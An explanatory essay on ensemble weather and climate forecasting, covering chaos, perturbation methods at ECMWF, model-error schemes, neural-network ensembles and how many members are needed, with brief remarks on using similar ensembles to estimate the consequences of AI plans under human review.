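# Ensemble forecasting in weather and climate science, and whether reviews of AI plans could report consequences the same way

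## Why one forecast is not enough, and what an ensemble is

Ensemble forecasting is a way to predict systems whose exact future nobody can work out. Forecasters run a computer model many times, changing the starting state or the model slightly each time, and estimate probabilities from the results. If 15 of 50 runs bring heavy rain to a city on Thursday, the raw forecast is a 30% chance of heavy rain. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. Weather services use ensembles for forecasts from days to seasons ahead, and climate scientists use them for projections over decades. People who must approve or reject an AI's plan have a related problem, because they also need to know what could follow and how likely each consequence is.

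A single run from the best estimate of current conditions does well on most days, so it was not obvious that dozens of runs were worth the extra computing time. Forecasters debated this through the 1980s, and one storm became the standard example.

### The storm of October 1987

In the early hours of 16 October 1987 a storm crossed southern England with gusts of up to 100 knots (115 mph). It killed 18 people in England and blew down about 15 million trees, according to the Met Office's *The Great Storm of 1987*, an account by Britain's national weather service. Forecasters had expected severe weather four or five days earlier. As the date came closer, their models moved the worst of it south, so that it would only skim the coast. Broadcasts on the evening of the 15th mentioned strong winds but gave heavy rain as the main feature. (The BBC's Michael Fish, who became notorious for telling viewers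 that no hurricane was coming, was talking about a different storm over the western Atlantic. He was right about that one.)

The next morning a BBC newsreader told the forecaster on duty, "you chaps were a fat lot of good last night". Palmer, the physicist who led much of the early work on ensembles at the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), recounts the exchange in his history, *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system*.

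The failure was awkward because it came at such a short lead time, meaning how far ahead a forecast applies. Experiments with global models in the 1960s had suggested that single forecasts could be useful at least ten days ahead, with a limit at around two weeks, but in this case they failed within a day. Palmer points out that the two-week limit is an average over many occasions, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast will be useful for that long.

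The forecasters of 1987 had poor tools, which could also explain the failed forecast. The Met Office's *Lessons and legacy of the Great Storm of 1987* mentions that few observations came from the Bay of Biscay, where the storm formed, and that the global model had grid boxes 150 km across. In *Reanalysis and Reforecast of Three Major European Storms of the 20th Century*, Jung, Klinker and Uppala (2003) reran the forecasts with ECMWF's 2003 system to test how much a better system would have helped. Runs started at midday on 12, 13 and 14 October all produced a major storm in roughly the right region, though the earliest brought it in about 12 hours late. The run started at midday on the 15th still largely missed the storm. Twelve hours ahead, it put the central pressure at about 970 hPa, when the true value was nearer 960. Adding the satellite data of the time did not help.

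So sixteen years of improvement in models had only slightly reduced the error that mattered most. That fits Palmer's view that a finer model cannot fix this kind of failure, and may even make it worse by resolving more sharply the instability that causes it. Gaps in the observations could still have contributed, because a rapidly growing error has to start from something nobody measured.

Jung and colleagues also ran an ensemble of 51 members for the same storm. At 36 and 60 hours ahead, it gave probabilities of up to 50% for gusts above 29 metres per second over north-west France. At 84 and 108 hours ahead, it gave about 10% in the Channel region. An emergency planner can use a forecast that gives such a storm a 10% chance, but not a single map that puts the storm in the wrong place. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that, because they chose three storms that really happened, their study does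 not show how often the same system would have raised false alarms.

The other two storms in the study were much easier to predict. Using observations made before weather satellites, the 2003 system predicted the 1953 North Sea storm, which flooded the Netherlands, 48 hours ahead and the 1962 Hamburg storm 84 hours ahead. This was partly because weather ships then covered the Atlantic well and partly because both storms were large. Some states of the atmosphere are more predictable than others, and forecasters knew this from experience long before they could calculate predictability.

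### Why small errors grow, and why some days are worse

The mathematics goes back to Lorenz (1963), *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, used a drastically simplified model of a fluid layer heated from below, with three equations for three quantities and no randomness. He started the system close to rest and computed it step by step. For about 1,650 steps, the system oscillated, and the oscillations slowly grew. After that, the circulation began to reverse direction at irregular intervals, and it never settled into a repeating pattern.

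Lorenz also proved that if a system stays within bounds and never settles towards repeating itself, its path is unstable in practice, so two states that differ imperceptibly can eventually lead to quite different ones. This property, called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, is central to what people now call chaos. Since nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, he concluded that precise forecasts of the sufficiently distant future are impossible by any method. He wrote that "sufficiently distant" could mean a few days or a few centuries for the real atmosphere, and that one way to find out was to compare pairs of model runs with almost identical starting states. The modellers of the 1960s did that and arrived at their estimate of two weeks.

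Sensitive dependence alone would not explain why 1987 was so much worse than an ordinary October night. For that one needs to look at how the error grows. Write the model as dX/dt = F(X), where X is the whole state of the system. A small error δX then grows according to

dδX/dt = (dF/dX) · δX.

In a linear system dF/dX is constant, so errors behave the same way every day. In a nonlinear system dF/dX depends on X, so how fast errors grow depends on the system's current state. An error barely changes for days from some starting states but becomes much larger within hours from others.

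### An example small enough to follow

A rule that updates a single number shows all of this. It starts with x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1−x), and repeats. The rule is closely related to Lorenz's fluid model. Lorenz noticed that each peak in one of his three quantities nearly determined the next, and he idealised the relation as a "tent" rule, which doubles any x below one half and replaces any larger x with 2−2x. Weisstein's *Logistic Map--r=4* shows that 4x(1−x) is the same tent rule on a stretched scale.

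Suppose the true starting value is 0.300000 and somebody measures it as 0.300001, an error of one millionth.

| Step | From 0.300000 | From 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 0.583 | 0.511 | 0.071 |
| 17 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.027 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
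| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The forecast is decent for 15 steps and worthless by step 20. *Lyapunov Exponent* (Knill, 2005) proves that, for almost every starting value, the error doubles at each step on average, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. Better measurement helps surprisingly little. Knill's example starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁶, ten billion times smaller than the one above, and the error reaches full size at around step 53, only 33 steps later than before.

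The doubling is only an average. The rule multiplies a small error by the size of 4 − 8x, which is zero at x = 0.5 and four at x = 0 and x = 1. Between steps 16 and 17 both paths are near the middle, and the gap shrinks. One step later they are near the top, and the gap almost quadruples. Forecasting would therefore be much harder on some days than on others, even with the same rule and the same instruments.

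The long-run distribution of x is still predictable. Let y = (2/π)·arcsin(√x). On this scale the rule becomes the tent map, and a typical path spends equal time in equal stretches of y. Since x = 0.25 corresponds to y = (2/π)·(π/6) = 1/3, x lies below 0.25 one third of the time in the long run, for almost any starting value. Someone who starts with a six-digit measurement can't say whether x will be below 0.25 at step 1,000, but can correctly give the probability as one third.

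In an ensemble, we start a large number of members evenly spread between 0.299999 and 0.300001 and measure the share below 0.25 at each step. At step 15 all of them are below 0.25, and at step 17 none are. The share then goes to 84%, 38%, 15%, 26% and 34%, and stays close to one third from then on.

Forecasters call the amount by which an ensemble's members differ from one another its spread, and usually measure it as their standard deviation. In this sequence the spread is tiny at step 10, and by step 22 the members cover nearly the whole range. The long-run figure of one third is the climatology, which is the frequency of an outcome over a long record. For weather, that means the record for a given place and season. Climatology is the baseline that any forecast has to beat, and by step 22 the ensemble no longer improves on it.

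A probability forecast is reliable, or calibrated, if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that events given a 30% chance occur about 30% of the time. It is sharp if its distribution is narrow. Someone who answers "one third" at every step is perfectly reliable but useless at step 15, when the members agree completely. A good forecast is as sharp as possible without losing reliability. The toy ensemble is reliable because its model is the true rule and its starting band accurately reflects the measurement error, but weather forecasters can't count on either condition.

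### Calculating the distribution, or sampling it

If the distribution is what lasts, one could try to calculate it directly and skip the individual runs. The equation for doing so has existed in essence since the nineteenth century. Ehrendorfer, in *The Liouville Equation in Atmospheric Predictability*, traces it to a result that the French mathematician Joseph Liouville published in 1838:

∂ρ/∂t + Σₖ ∂(ρ·Ẋₖ)/∂Xₖ = 0.

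Here ρ is the probability density over all possible states, the Xₖ are the model's variables, and Ẋₖ is the rate at which each variable changes in the model. The equation treats probability as a fluid that flows between states according to the model, without being created or destroyed.

One of Ehrendorfer's examples has a single variable, x, that follows the rule dx/dt = x − x³. Any positive x moves toward +1 and any negative x toward −1. Suppose the best estimate of the starting value is zero, with a bell-shaped uncertainty of standard deviation 0.1. Half the probability ends up near +1 and half near −1. The average outcome is zero, but almost none of the outcomes are near zero. If the starting uncertainty is centred on 0.05 instead, the chance of ending up near +1 is about 69%, and the chance of ending up near −1 is about 31%. A single run from 0.05 would go to +1 and would not show the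 31% chance of ending up near −1.

This route is hopeless for the atmosphere. If each variable is divided into just ten intervals, Lorenz's three variables need 1,000 cells, and a hundred variables, still a very small weather model, need 10¹⁰⁰. The American meteorologist Edward Epstein looked for a compromise in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969). *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (Lewis 2014) describes his method, which tracks only the mean and variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. On a small set of equations, the method gave significantly smaller errors than a single forecast and produced useful forecasts further ahead, but it needed far more computing. A model with a million variables has about 500 billion variances and covariances, and in a nonlinear system these depend on higher-order terms, which the method has to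 drop beyond some order. Palmer concludes that low-order approximations of this kind are not reliable for the real atmosphere.

Forecasters therefore pick a manageable number of plausible starting states, run the ordinary model from each, and count how many runs produce a given outcome. The sampling error in the resulting probability depends on the number of runs and hardly at all on the number of variables in the model, so a few dozen runs can be informative about a system with millions of variables. An ensemble could also reuse the forecasting software that centres already had, while the Liouville approach would have meant starting almost from scratch.

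### Computational irreducibility

Computational irreducibility, which is easy to confuse with chaos, is a second reason why a future can be hard to know. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible when no method of finding out what it will do takes much less work than running it step by step. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives its position in a thousand years without working through the years between. Wolfram contrasts this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change colour together according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. For some rules, the only apparent way to find the thousandth row is to work out the 999 before it.

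In that example, the starting row and the rule are both known exactly. Chaos makes forecasting hard because the forecaster cannot measure the starting state well enough, but irreducibility remains even with perfect information because the computation cannot be shortened. Wolfram argues that irreducibility must occur at least sometimes, because certain systems are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other computation. Such a system could imitate any device built to outrun it, and the device would then have to outrun itself. He says only that the particular rules he illustrates appear irreducible.

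The map 4x(1−x) is both chaotic and reducible, so chaos does not imply irreducibility. Wolfram's note on reduced formulas in continuous systems gives the map's value after t steps as sin²(2ᵗ·arcsin√x), so anyone can calculate step 1,000 without calculating the steps before it. But the formula doesn't help a forecaster with an imperfect measurement, because the factor 2ᵗ also multiplies the measurement error.

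An ensemble estimates how often each outcome occurs, rather than predicting which one will. Irreducibility still applies, because each run must be computed step by step, so fifty members take roughly fifty times the computation of one. Weather models finish before the weather does because they are far coarser than the atmosphere, and that coarseness is itself a source of error. Someone reviewing an AI's plan could also use an ensemble. Where the consequences depend on many people and machines reacting to one another, it may be impossible to establish in advance which of them will follow, but a set of simulated runs could still give an idea of how often a serious harm occurs, provided the model behind them is trustworthy.

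### From monthly forecasts to daily ones

Ensembles entered routine forecasting through long-range forecasts, where nobody expected a single run to work. In the early 1980s, a branch of the Met Office sold 30-day outlooks to utilities and other customers, made mostly with statistical methods that already produced probabilities. When Palmer's team there began to use a global model, it was natural to present its output as probabilities too. They ran seven forecasts from starting states 12 hours apart and grouped the results by weather pattern. ECMWF's *Ensembles and probabilities in the 1980s* describes the first real-time attempt, started from 15 September 1985, in which four members produced one pattern over the Pacific and North America and three produced another. A quasi-operational service followed in November, and Palmer believes it was the first of its kind in the world.

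Applying the idea to forecasts of a few days took another seven years. Opponents at ECMWF held that the centre should use its computing power to improve the single forecast, which would eventually eliminate the occasional disastrous forecast, and some doubted that anyone could use probabilities. Others wanted a compromise in which a centre would keep its single forecast and attach a warning when it looked unreliable. The Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes summed up this view in his remark that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of the forecast skill". Palmer answered with the example of the 1987 storm. Telling people that a forecast of a fairly quiet day might contain a large error does not warn them of hurricane-force gusts. Averaging several runs would not have warned them either, because averaging smooths away the extremes that people most need to hear about.

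ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction both began operational ensemble forecasts around the same time, ECMWF in December 1992. By ECMWF's account, its first ensembles had 33 members on a grid of about 210 km and ran three times a week, forecasting up to ten days ahead. The Met Office's method of starting members 12 hours apart would not have worked for that many members, because the oldest starting state would have been about two weeks out of date. ECMWF instead had to calculate its perturbations, the small deliberate changes that make the members differ.

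## Building the ensemble: starting states, model error and the number of runs

ECMWF's global model describes the atmosphere with roughly a billion numbers, and its ensemble has about fifty members. Forecasters have to pick a starting state for each member from the enormous range that the observations allow. A weather service estimates the current state by data assimilation, which corrects a forecast from a few hours earlier with new observations, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate. Forecasters call this single best estimate the analysis. ECMWF first tried the simplest way to get more starting states, which is to add random noise to the analysis, about as large as its likely error, but this didn't work.

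### Why random noise failed

Tony Hollingsworth, ECMWF's longtime head of research, ran pairs of forecasts that differed only by random noise, drawn independently at each place and time. Palmer recounts that the noise died away exponentially instead of growing. Noise that changes from one grid point to the next consists entirely of very small features, which models smooth out much faster than the real atmosphere does. *Perturbations in the ECMWF ensemble* (Buizza, 2022) quotes a 1979 report in which Hollingsworth called his results inconclusive, because even perturbations with a realistic balance between wind and pressure had difficulty surviving the procedure that prepared a starting state for the model.

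*25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (Buizza and Richardson, 2017) reports that the ensemble members stayed too alike to show what else might happen. Forecasters in the United States meanwhile combined runs started at different times, as the Met Office did for its monthly outlooks, but this gave reasonable results only for forecasts more than about a week ahead.

Even if the random noise had persisted, there would still have been a sampling problem, which ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes as one of credibility. When a few dozen random perturbations produce forecasts that all agree, either the weather is unusually predictable that day, or errors can grow in only a few of the billion possible directions and the perturbations missed them. A forecaster can't tell which, and the second case can lead to a confident forecast of a quiet night before a storm.

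### Singular vectors

ECMWF decided to look for the perturbations that would grow fastest. Write x for a small perturbation to today's analysis, and M for the linear operator that carries it forward 48 hours along the current forecast. The leading singular vector is the x that maximises

‖Mx‖² / ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the total energy of the perturbation. The second singular vector grows most among the perturbations at right angles to the first, and so on.

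Palmer came to this method while comparing two phases of a large pressure pattern over the Pacific and North America. Perturbations grew much more strongly in one phase, so he expected the standard stability calculation to give a higher growth rate for that phase. The calculation, which finds patterns that keep their shape as they grow or decay, gave a lower one, and for some weeks he believed his code had a bug.

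A small example shows how this can happen. Imagine a system with only two patterns that keep their shape as they shrink, drawn as arrows of length 1 pointing 10 degrees apart. At each step, the first shrinks to 90% of its length and the second to 50%. If the starting perturbation is the difference between the two arrows, its length is 0.17. It grows to 0.42 after one step and 0.61 after three, three and a half times its original length. This happens because the two patterns almost cancel at the start, but the second fades too quickly to keep cancelling the first. The perturbation eventually decays, but a weather forecast covers the period before that. In the atmosphere, patterns overlap like this wherever the wind changes with height or latitude, which is almost everywhere.

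ECMWF calculates the vectors with a coarse, linearised version of its model and the adjoint of that version, which traces sensitivities backwards in time. An iterative algorithm finds the leading 50 vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, and another five for each of several regions around tropical cyclones. For each member, ECMWF adds up the vectors using random weights from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at three standard deviations. The distribution's width depends on the estimated analysis error multiplied by a factor, which ECMWF sets by trial to give the ensemble enough spread.

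These perturbations start small, where observations constrain the analysis least, and grow into weather systems within two days, so the model's smoothing does not damp them out. They also make a small spread more believable. The documentation cites a test in a simplified model of the atmosphere, where a small spread among a few singular-vector members reliably indicated a small spread in a much larger random ensemble. A competing type of perturbation was much less reliable.

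The method needs an adjoint model, which no other operational centre had in 1992. Its results also depend on how one measures the size of a perturbation, although Palmer regards this as a strength, because the natural measure is the likely error of the analysis and energy approximates that well. The first version had flaws that emerged only in daily use. Buizza's *The ECMWF initial ensemble perturbation strategy* describes how, in the northern summer, the fastest-growing vectors clustered in the southern hemisphere, where it was winter, and left the north with too little spread. ECMWF fixed this by calculating the vectors separately for each region.

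Singular vectors are deliberately chosen to represent the errors that grow fastest, so the share of ensemble members that show a storm estimates its probability only if the designers have scaled the perturbations well. They can check this only by comparing many forecasts with what happened.

### Bred vectors

The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) used the ordinary model, without an adjoint, to find the growing errors. Its forecasters ran the model for a short time from an analysis, once with a random perturbation added and once without. They shrank the difference between the two runs to the size of the original perturbation, added it to the next analysis and repeated the cycle. Errors that decay disappear after a few rounds, leaving a mixture of those that have been growing recently.

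Buizza and Richardson give the reasoning behind this "breeding". Data assimilation is itself a cycle, and each round of observations reduces the errors it reveals. The growing errors that remain then build up again while the decaying ones fade, so the analysis tends to accumulate growing errors.

Palmer objects that breeding shrinks the whole difference by the same factor, whereas observations greatly reduce errors larger than the gaps between the instruments but have little effect on smaller ones. A bred vector will therefore tend to have too much of its error at large scales. Comparisons from 2017 fit this view. The spread of ECMWF's ensemble closely matched its errors, while the ensembles of NCEP and the Met Office, neither of which used singular vectors, had too little spread. Palmer warns that this does not prove the point, because the three systems differed in other ways. Better evidence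 comes from a test in which ECMWF removed the singular vectors from its own ensemble, which then also had too little spread.

### Ensembles of analyses

Both methods identify errors that grow. Another approach is to repeat the data assimilation to estimate which errors the analysis probably contains.

The ensemble Kalman filter does this with a continuously running ensemble. Each member forecasts a few hours ahead, to the time of the next observations, and the differences between the members show how uncertain that forecast is. If the members' temperatures at a weather station have variance P and the thermometer's error has variance R, the filter moves each member a fraction P/(P + R) of the way towards the observation. Each member gets its own copy of the observation with a little random noise added, because otherwise the members would end up too similar. With a standard deviation of 2°C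 among the members and 1°C for the thermometer, the fraction is 4/5, so a member that forecast 10°C moves to 12.4°C if its copy of the observation is 13°C.

The filter can also correct places without a thermometer. If members that are warm at the station also tend to be warm in the next valley, with a covariance of 3, the valley's temperature moves by 3/5 of the same gap. Because the covariances come from the ensemble, the estimated uncertainty changes with the day's weather, and the filter needs no adjoint. But a small ensemble also contains chance correlations, which would let a temperature reading in Spain wrongly change the wind estimate over Finland. This is one reason ensembles that estimate the analysis need more members than forecast ensembles do. Buizza and Richardson report clear benefits from increasing the number to a few hundred.

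The Canadian weather service, which started the third operational ensemble in 1995, simulated every source of error it could, including errors in the observations and in the model. ECMWF has used its own version of this approach, called the ensemble of data assimilations (EDA), since June 2010. It runs its full data assimilation 50 times, each time adding noise to the observations, as large as their estimated errors, and making random changes to the model. The 50 resulting analyses differ more over a poorly observed ocean than where instruments are dense and accurate.

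ECMWF still adds singular vectors to the EDA because its experiments show that the EDA does not yet represent every source of uncertainty accurately. If it did, the EDA would be all an ensemble needed. The EDA covers errors that have grown in the past, while the singular vectors cover those likely to dominate from the second day on. The singular vectors can also be seen as compensating for uncertainty that the rest of the system fails to represent. ECMWF was able to reduce their amplitude when it improved the EDA in 2024.

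The EDA takes too long to finish before the forecast has to start, so ECMWF builds the starting states from the previous round's six-hour forecasts, shifting them all so that their average matches the latest analysis. After ECMWF increased the EDA's resolution, its tropical cyclones became deeper, and the shift sometimes produced unrealistic cyclones in the starting states. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) illustrates this with Cyclone Freddy. Since 12 May 2026, ECMWF has shifted only features with wavelengths above about 250 km in the upper air, and has left smaller ones as they were in each EDA member.

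### Errors in the model itself

ECMWF's first ensembles varied only the starting state. This was a reasonable first step, because studies had shown that when two centres' forecasts disagreed, the cause was usually their analyses (their estimates of the starting state) rather than their models. But because the ensembles left out model error, they were underdispersed, meaning that their spread was too small and reality fell outside it too often. Palmer recalls that this was noticeable by day 7 outside the tropics and severe by day 3 within them. Larger starting perturbations would have corrected the spread at day 7 but made it too large in the first days.

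Much of that error comes from processes smaller than a grid box, such as thunderstorms, turbulence and the formation of raindrops. The model can't compute them directly, so it estimates their combined effect on each box with simplified formulas called parametrisations. Modellers can represent the uncertainty in these formulas in several ways.

One way to represent model error is to use several models, which may differ entirely or only in one component, such as the thunderstorm scheme. This is the only approach that varies the structure of the formulas, but each model takes work to build and maintain, and nobody designed the set of existing models to match the range of possible errors.

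Another way to represent model error is to keep one model and give each member different values for its uncertain parameters. The Canadian ensemble did this, and so did the Met Office for climate projections. Palmer thought the approach "quite preposterous". He had written a parametrisation himself, for the drag that mountains exert on the air through waves. It assumed the simplest linear theory of waves, and no choice of parameter values could make up for what that theory omits. His colleague Martin Miller also objected that the schemes for convection, cloud, radiation and turbulence have to balance one another in a grid box with a thunderstorm, and changing a parameter in one of them upsets the balance.

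They therefore perturbed the total. In the scheme now known as SPPT (stochastically perturbed parametrisation tendencies), the model's equation becomes

dX/dt = D(X) + (1 + r)·P(X),

where D is the part the model computes directly, P is the combined effect of all the parametrisations, and r is a random number that varies over space and time. If r is 0.3, everything the small-scale processes do in that box is 30% stronger. The balance between the schemes survives, and members can differ even if they start from the same state. ECMWF introduced SPPT in October 1998 and used it for 26 years. (Some centres also feed random energy back from unresolved scales to larger ones. ECMWF did so for a time, but by 2017 the scheme brought no significant benefit and the centre planned to switch it off.)

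Because of its simplicity, SPPT did not conserve water. When a storm turns water vapour into rain, SPPT may remove 30% more vapour from the air without changing the amount of rain that the unperturbed scheme calculated for the ground, so some water disappears from the model. Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP*, measured the missing or surplus moisture and found that in places it was nearly as large as the rainfall itself. ECMWF had been applying a global correction to make the totals add up, which in effect moved water and energy around the planet in ways that no physical process does. According to slides from ECMWF, SPPT also used the same amplitude for every process in all weather, although some processes are much better understood than others. Because it multiplied everything in a column of air by the same factor,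 it could strengthen or weaken a storm's heating but could not move the heating higher up.

On 12 November 2024 ECMWF replaced SPPT with SPP (stochastically perturbed parametrisations), which applies the random changes inside the schemes. The schemes' developers chose 27 uncertain elements, including the speed at which rain and snow fall, the rate at which rising clouds mix with the air around them, and the humidity at which cloud starts to form. Each has its own probability distribution and its own random map. The maps combine patterns about 1,000 km across that last about three days with patterns about 3,000 km across that last about 30 days. Because the scheme computes its rainfall from the perturbed values, the water budget closes about as well as in the unperturbed model.

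The change improved forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground but slightly worsened forecasts of winds higher up in the tropics. Removing SPPT also increased some average errors, because it had been shifting the model's averages in ways that happened to cancel the underlying model's errors in some regions. In May 2026, ECMWF narrowed SPP's perturbations to surface friction because some members had excessive winds near the surface, according to its *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*.

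Much of SPP resembles the perturbed parameters that Palmer and Miller rejected. Miller's objection is partly met, since the perturbed schemes conserve both water and energy. Much of Palmer's objection still applies, because if a formula has the wrong form, varying the numbers in it explores only part of the error. SPP was chosen for its physical consistency and its results, and Palmer's 2018 remark that no alternative had improved on SPPT's scores is no longer true.

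### Members from a neural network

Neural networks trained on past weather can now produce ensembles far faster than physical models. The first such networks were poorly suited to this because their developers had trained them to minimise squared error. If a storm might go north or south, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a blurred average of the two, and forecasts from these networks lose more detail with every step. Ensembles of them tended to have too little spread (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*). Varying the starting state helps only a little, because these networks turn similar starting states into nearly identical forecasts (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*). Forecasters had a similar problem in the 1980s, for a different reason.

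The solution is to feed random numbers into the network and train it to use them well. ECMWF's AIFS ENS, operational since July 2025, is trained with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a measure of the distance between a forecast distribution and what happened. In training, two copies of the network start from the same past analysis with different random noise, and each forecasts the next six hours. Training minimises the score, which is based on the distance between each forecast and the real outcome, minus part of the distance between the two forecasts. If the noise had no effect, the forecasts would be identical and nothing would be subtracted. If the noise made them wildly different, the added error would outweigh the amount subtracted. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, the network learns to turn the noise into differences about as large as the real uncertainty.

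After training, each random seed gives a different member, with new noise at every step, so ECMWF can produce as many members as it wants from one set of weights (the network's numbers, set during training). Even the control member contains this noise, whereas in a physical ensemble it runs without perturbations.

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), is also trained on the CRPS but adds randomness differently. AIFS ENS has separate noise for each point of an internal grid, whereas WeatherNext 2 draws just 32 random numbers per member at each step and feeds them into every layer, using the same numbers for the whole globe. This has the effect of slightly changing the network's weights. One forecast step contains about 87 million values, which 32 numbers can't adjust separately, so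 the changes have to be coordinated across regions even though the training score is calculated separately for each location. The members also differ because they come from four independently trained networks, each supplying 14 of the 56. The random numbers represent what is unpredictable given the starting state, and the four networks represent the uncertainty that remains because the training data are limited.

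GenCast, an earlier model from the same company, uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts each 12-hour step with random noise in place of the weather map and refines it repeatedly, guided by the two preceding maps, until it looks like a plausible next state. Different noise leads to a different plausible state. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report in *GenCast* that a 15-day ensemble takes eight minutes. That is faster than a physical model but slower than the newer networks, because each step requires many passes through the network. Alet and colleagues' network is three times larger than GenCast's and takes twice as many steps, but runs eight times faster because it needs only one pass per step.

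Even a trained network with no randomness can produce an ensemble. Adamov and colleagues took four such models and multiplied their weights by 1 + σξ, where ξ is a random number drawn separately for each weight and σ is typically a few hundredths. Each member keeps its altered weights for the entire forecast. The method needs no further training and recovers much of the skill of purpose-built ensembles, but the best part of the network to perturb was different in every model, so each one needs its own tuning. When the method failed, it was usually because a member became warmer or colder everywhere at once, which gave too much spread in the global average.

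A related method is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, left it on during forecasts from three networks trained on the CRPS. The dropout mostly disturbed the tropics, but over the next three days the spread grew most in the storm tracks of the middle latitudes. The map of its growth had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of how unstable the atmosphere is there. The network had learned from data, without anyone building it in, roughly the pattern of error growth that ECMWF calculates with singular vectors.

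All of these systems depend on physical models. They learn mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, made by correcting a physical model's output with old observations. They also start from analyses that a physical model helped to make. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, AIFS ENS members also take their starting perturbations from the EDA and singular vectors. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, found too much spread in many upper-air variables, probably because ECMWF had scaled the perturbations for a physical model with larger errors. ECMWF later prepared a new version of its physical model for May 2026, but forecasts from the existing AIFS ENS got worse when they started from the new model's analyses. ECMWF therefore had to retrain the network and replace both systems on the same day (ECMWF, 2026).

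### How many members

A physics-based ensemble has to finish in about an hour to be useful, so every extra member uses computing time that could go to finer resolution or longer forecasts. The right number of members depends on what people want from the ensemble.

About ten members are enough for the ensemble average. If the members and the real weather behave like draws from the same distribution, the squared error of an average of M members is 1 + 1/M times that of an average of infinitely many. With ten members, the typical error is therefore only about 5% larger than with infinitely many.

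Probabilities need more. If an event has probability p in the model, the share of M independent members that show it has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/M).

With 50 members and a true 10% chance, the standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.1 × 0.9/50) = 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. On average five members would show the event, but three or seven would not be unusual. Halving the error takes four times as many members.

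Rare events are harder to estimate, because they may not appear in any member. If each of 50 members independently has a 2% chance of producing an event, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Members | Standard error for a 10% event | Chance that no member shows a 2% event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 82% |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 13% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 2% |

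A forecaster who sees no storm in 50 members cannot rule one out. It takes about 150 members to have a 95% chance of seeing a 2% event at least once, and about 3,000 for an event with a chance of one in a thousand.

Experience is consistent with the arithmetic. Palmer considers 30 or more members necessary for probabilities. Buizza and Richardson report that going from 10 members to about 50 clearly improved forecasts of large weather systems, and that further members added less on average but still helped with rare events. ECMWF runs 50 members and a control for forecasts up to 15 days. For forecasts up to 46 days, it runs 100 members and a control on a coarser grid. Neural networks may change the compromise. Cheon's system produces 51 members for 15 days in 69 seconds on a single graphics processor, and other researchers have run ensembles with thousands of members.

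### The error that all members share

The p in the formula is the probability in the model. If the model is wrong, adding members brings the estimate closer to the wrong number. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 10% but the model produces one in only 4% of its runs. With 50 members, the typical error of the stated probability is about 6.6 points, of which the model's own error accounts for 6. With 5,000 members, the typical error is still 6.0 points, although the forecast looks much more precise.

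Lang and Magnusson describe a heatwave in France on 30 April 2025, when ECMWF's physical ensemble underestimated the temperatures even a day ahead. It made similar errors in other warm spells that spring and early summer, and ECMWF was still looking for the cause months later. Running 500 members of the same model would most likely have given 500 forecasts that were too cool. Simulations of a plan's consequences would have the same weakness, because running one model a thousand times cannot show a reaction that the model leaves out.

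Perturbing the model reduces the shared error only in the parts that someone thought to perturb. SPP varies 27 quantities, and an error in any other part of the model is the same in every member. The four networks behind WeatherNext 2 start training from different random weights, but they have the same design and training data, so they can also share errors.

A different model can help if it makes different mistakes. In France, AIFS ENS came closer to the observed temperatures than the physical ensemble did. Two weeks earlier, it had not improved on the physical ensemble's forecasts of Storm Hans, which brought up to 446 mm of precipitation in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles indicated early that an extreme event was possible, but both underestimated the peak amounts, AIFS ENS by more than the physical ensemble. Lang and Magnusson think resolution is a likely reason for the difference.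 The physical model's grid points are about 9 km apart, while those of AIFS ENS are about 30 km apart, which is too coarse for many Alpine valleys.

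## Turning many runs into probabilities and scenarios

Each run of ECMWF's main ensemble produces 51 global weather forecasts, called members. Forecasters can view the members as "postage stamps", a page of 51 small pressure maps, but nobody has time to do that for every variable, region and day. They mostly work from summaries, and every summary leaves out something that another user might need.

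ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products*, part of its guide for forecasters, warns against following whichever member best matches the weather after 12 hours, because a member's performance in that period has little bearing on its skill beyond 48 hours. Forecasters therefore treat all members as equally likely, and most summaries begin by counting them.

### Threshold probabilities

The simplest summary is the share of members in which an event happens. On 27 July 2017, for example, ECMWF mapped the probability that more than 5 mm of rain would fall on 29 July, and north-west Turkey stood out as a region at risk.

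The most useful threshold is the point at which a user would have to act. The time window also matters. For extreme gusts, ECMWF counts members over a full 24 hours, because people need to know whether a damaging gust may come more than they need to know the exact hour. Two thresholds give the probability of a range. If the maximum temperature in Vilnius has a 20% chance of reaching 20°C and a 25% chance of staying at or below 15°C, it has a 55% chance of falling in between.

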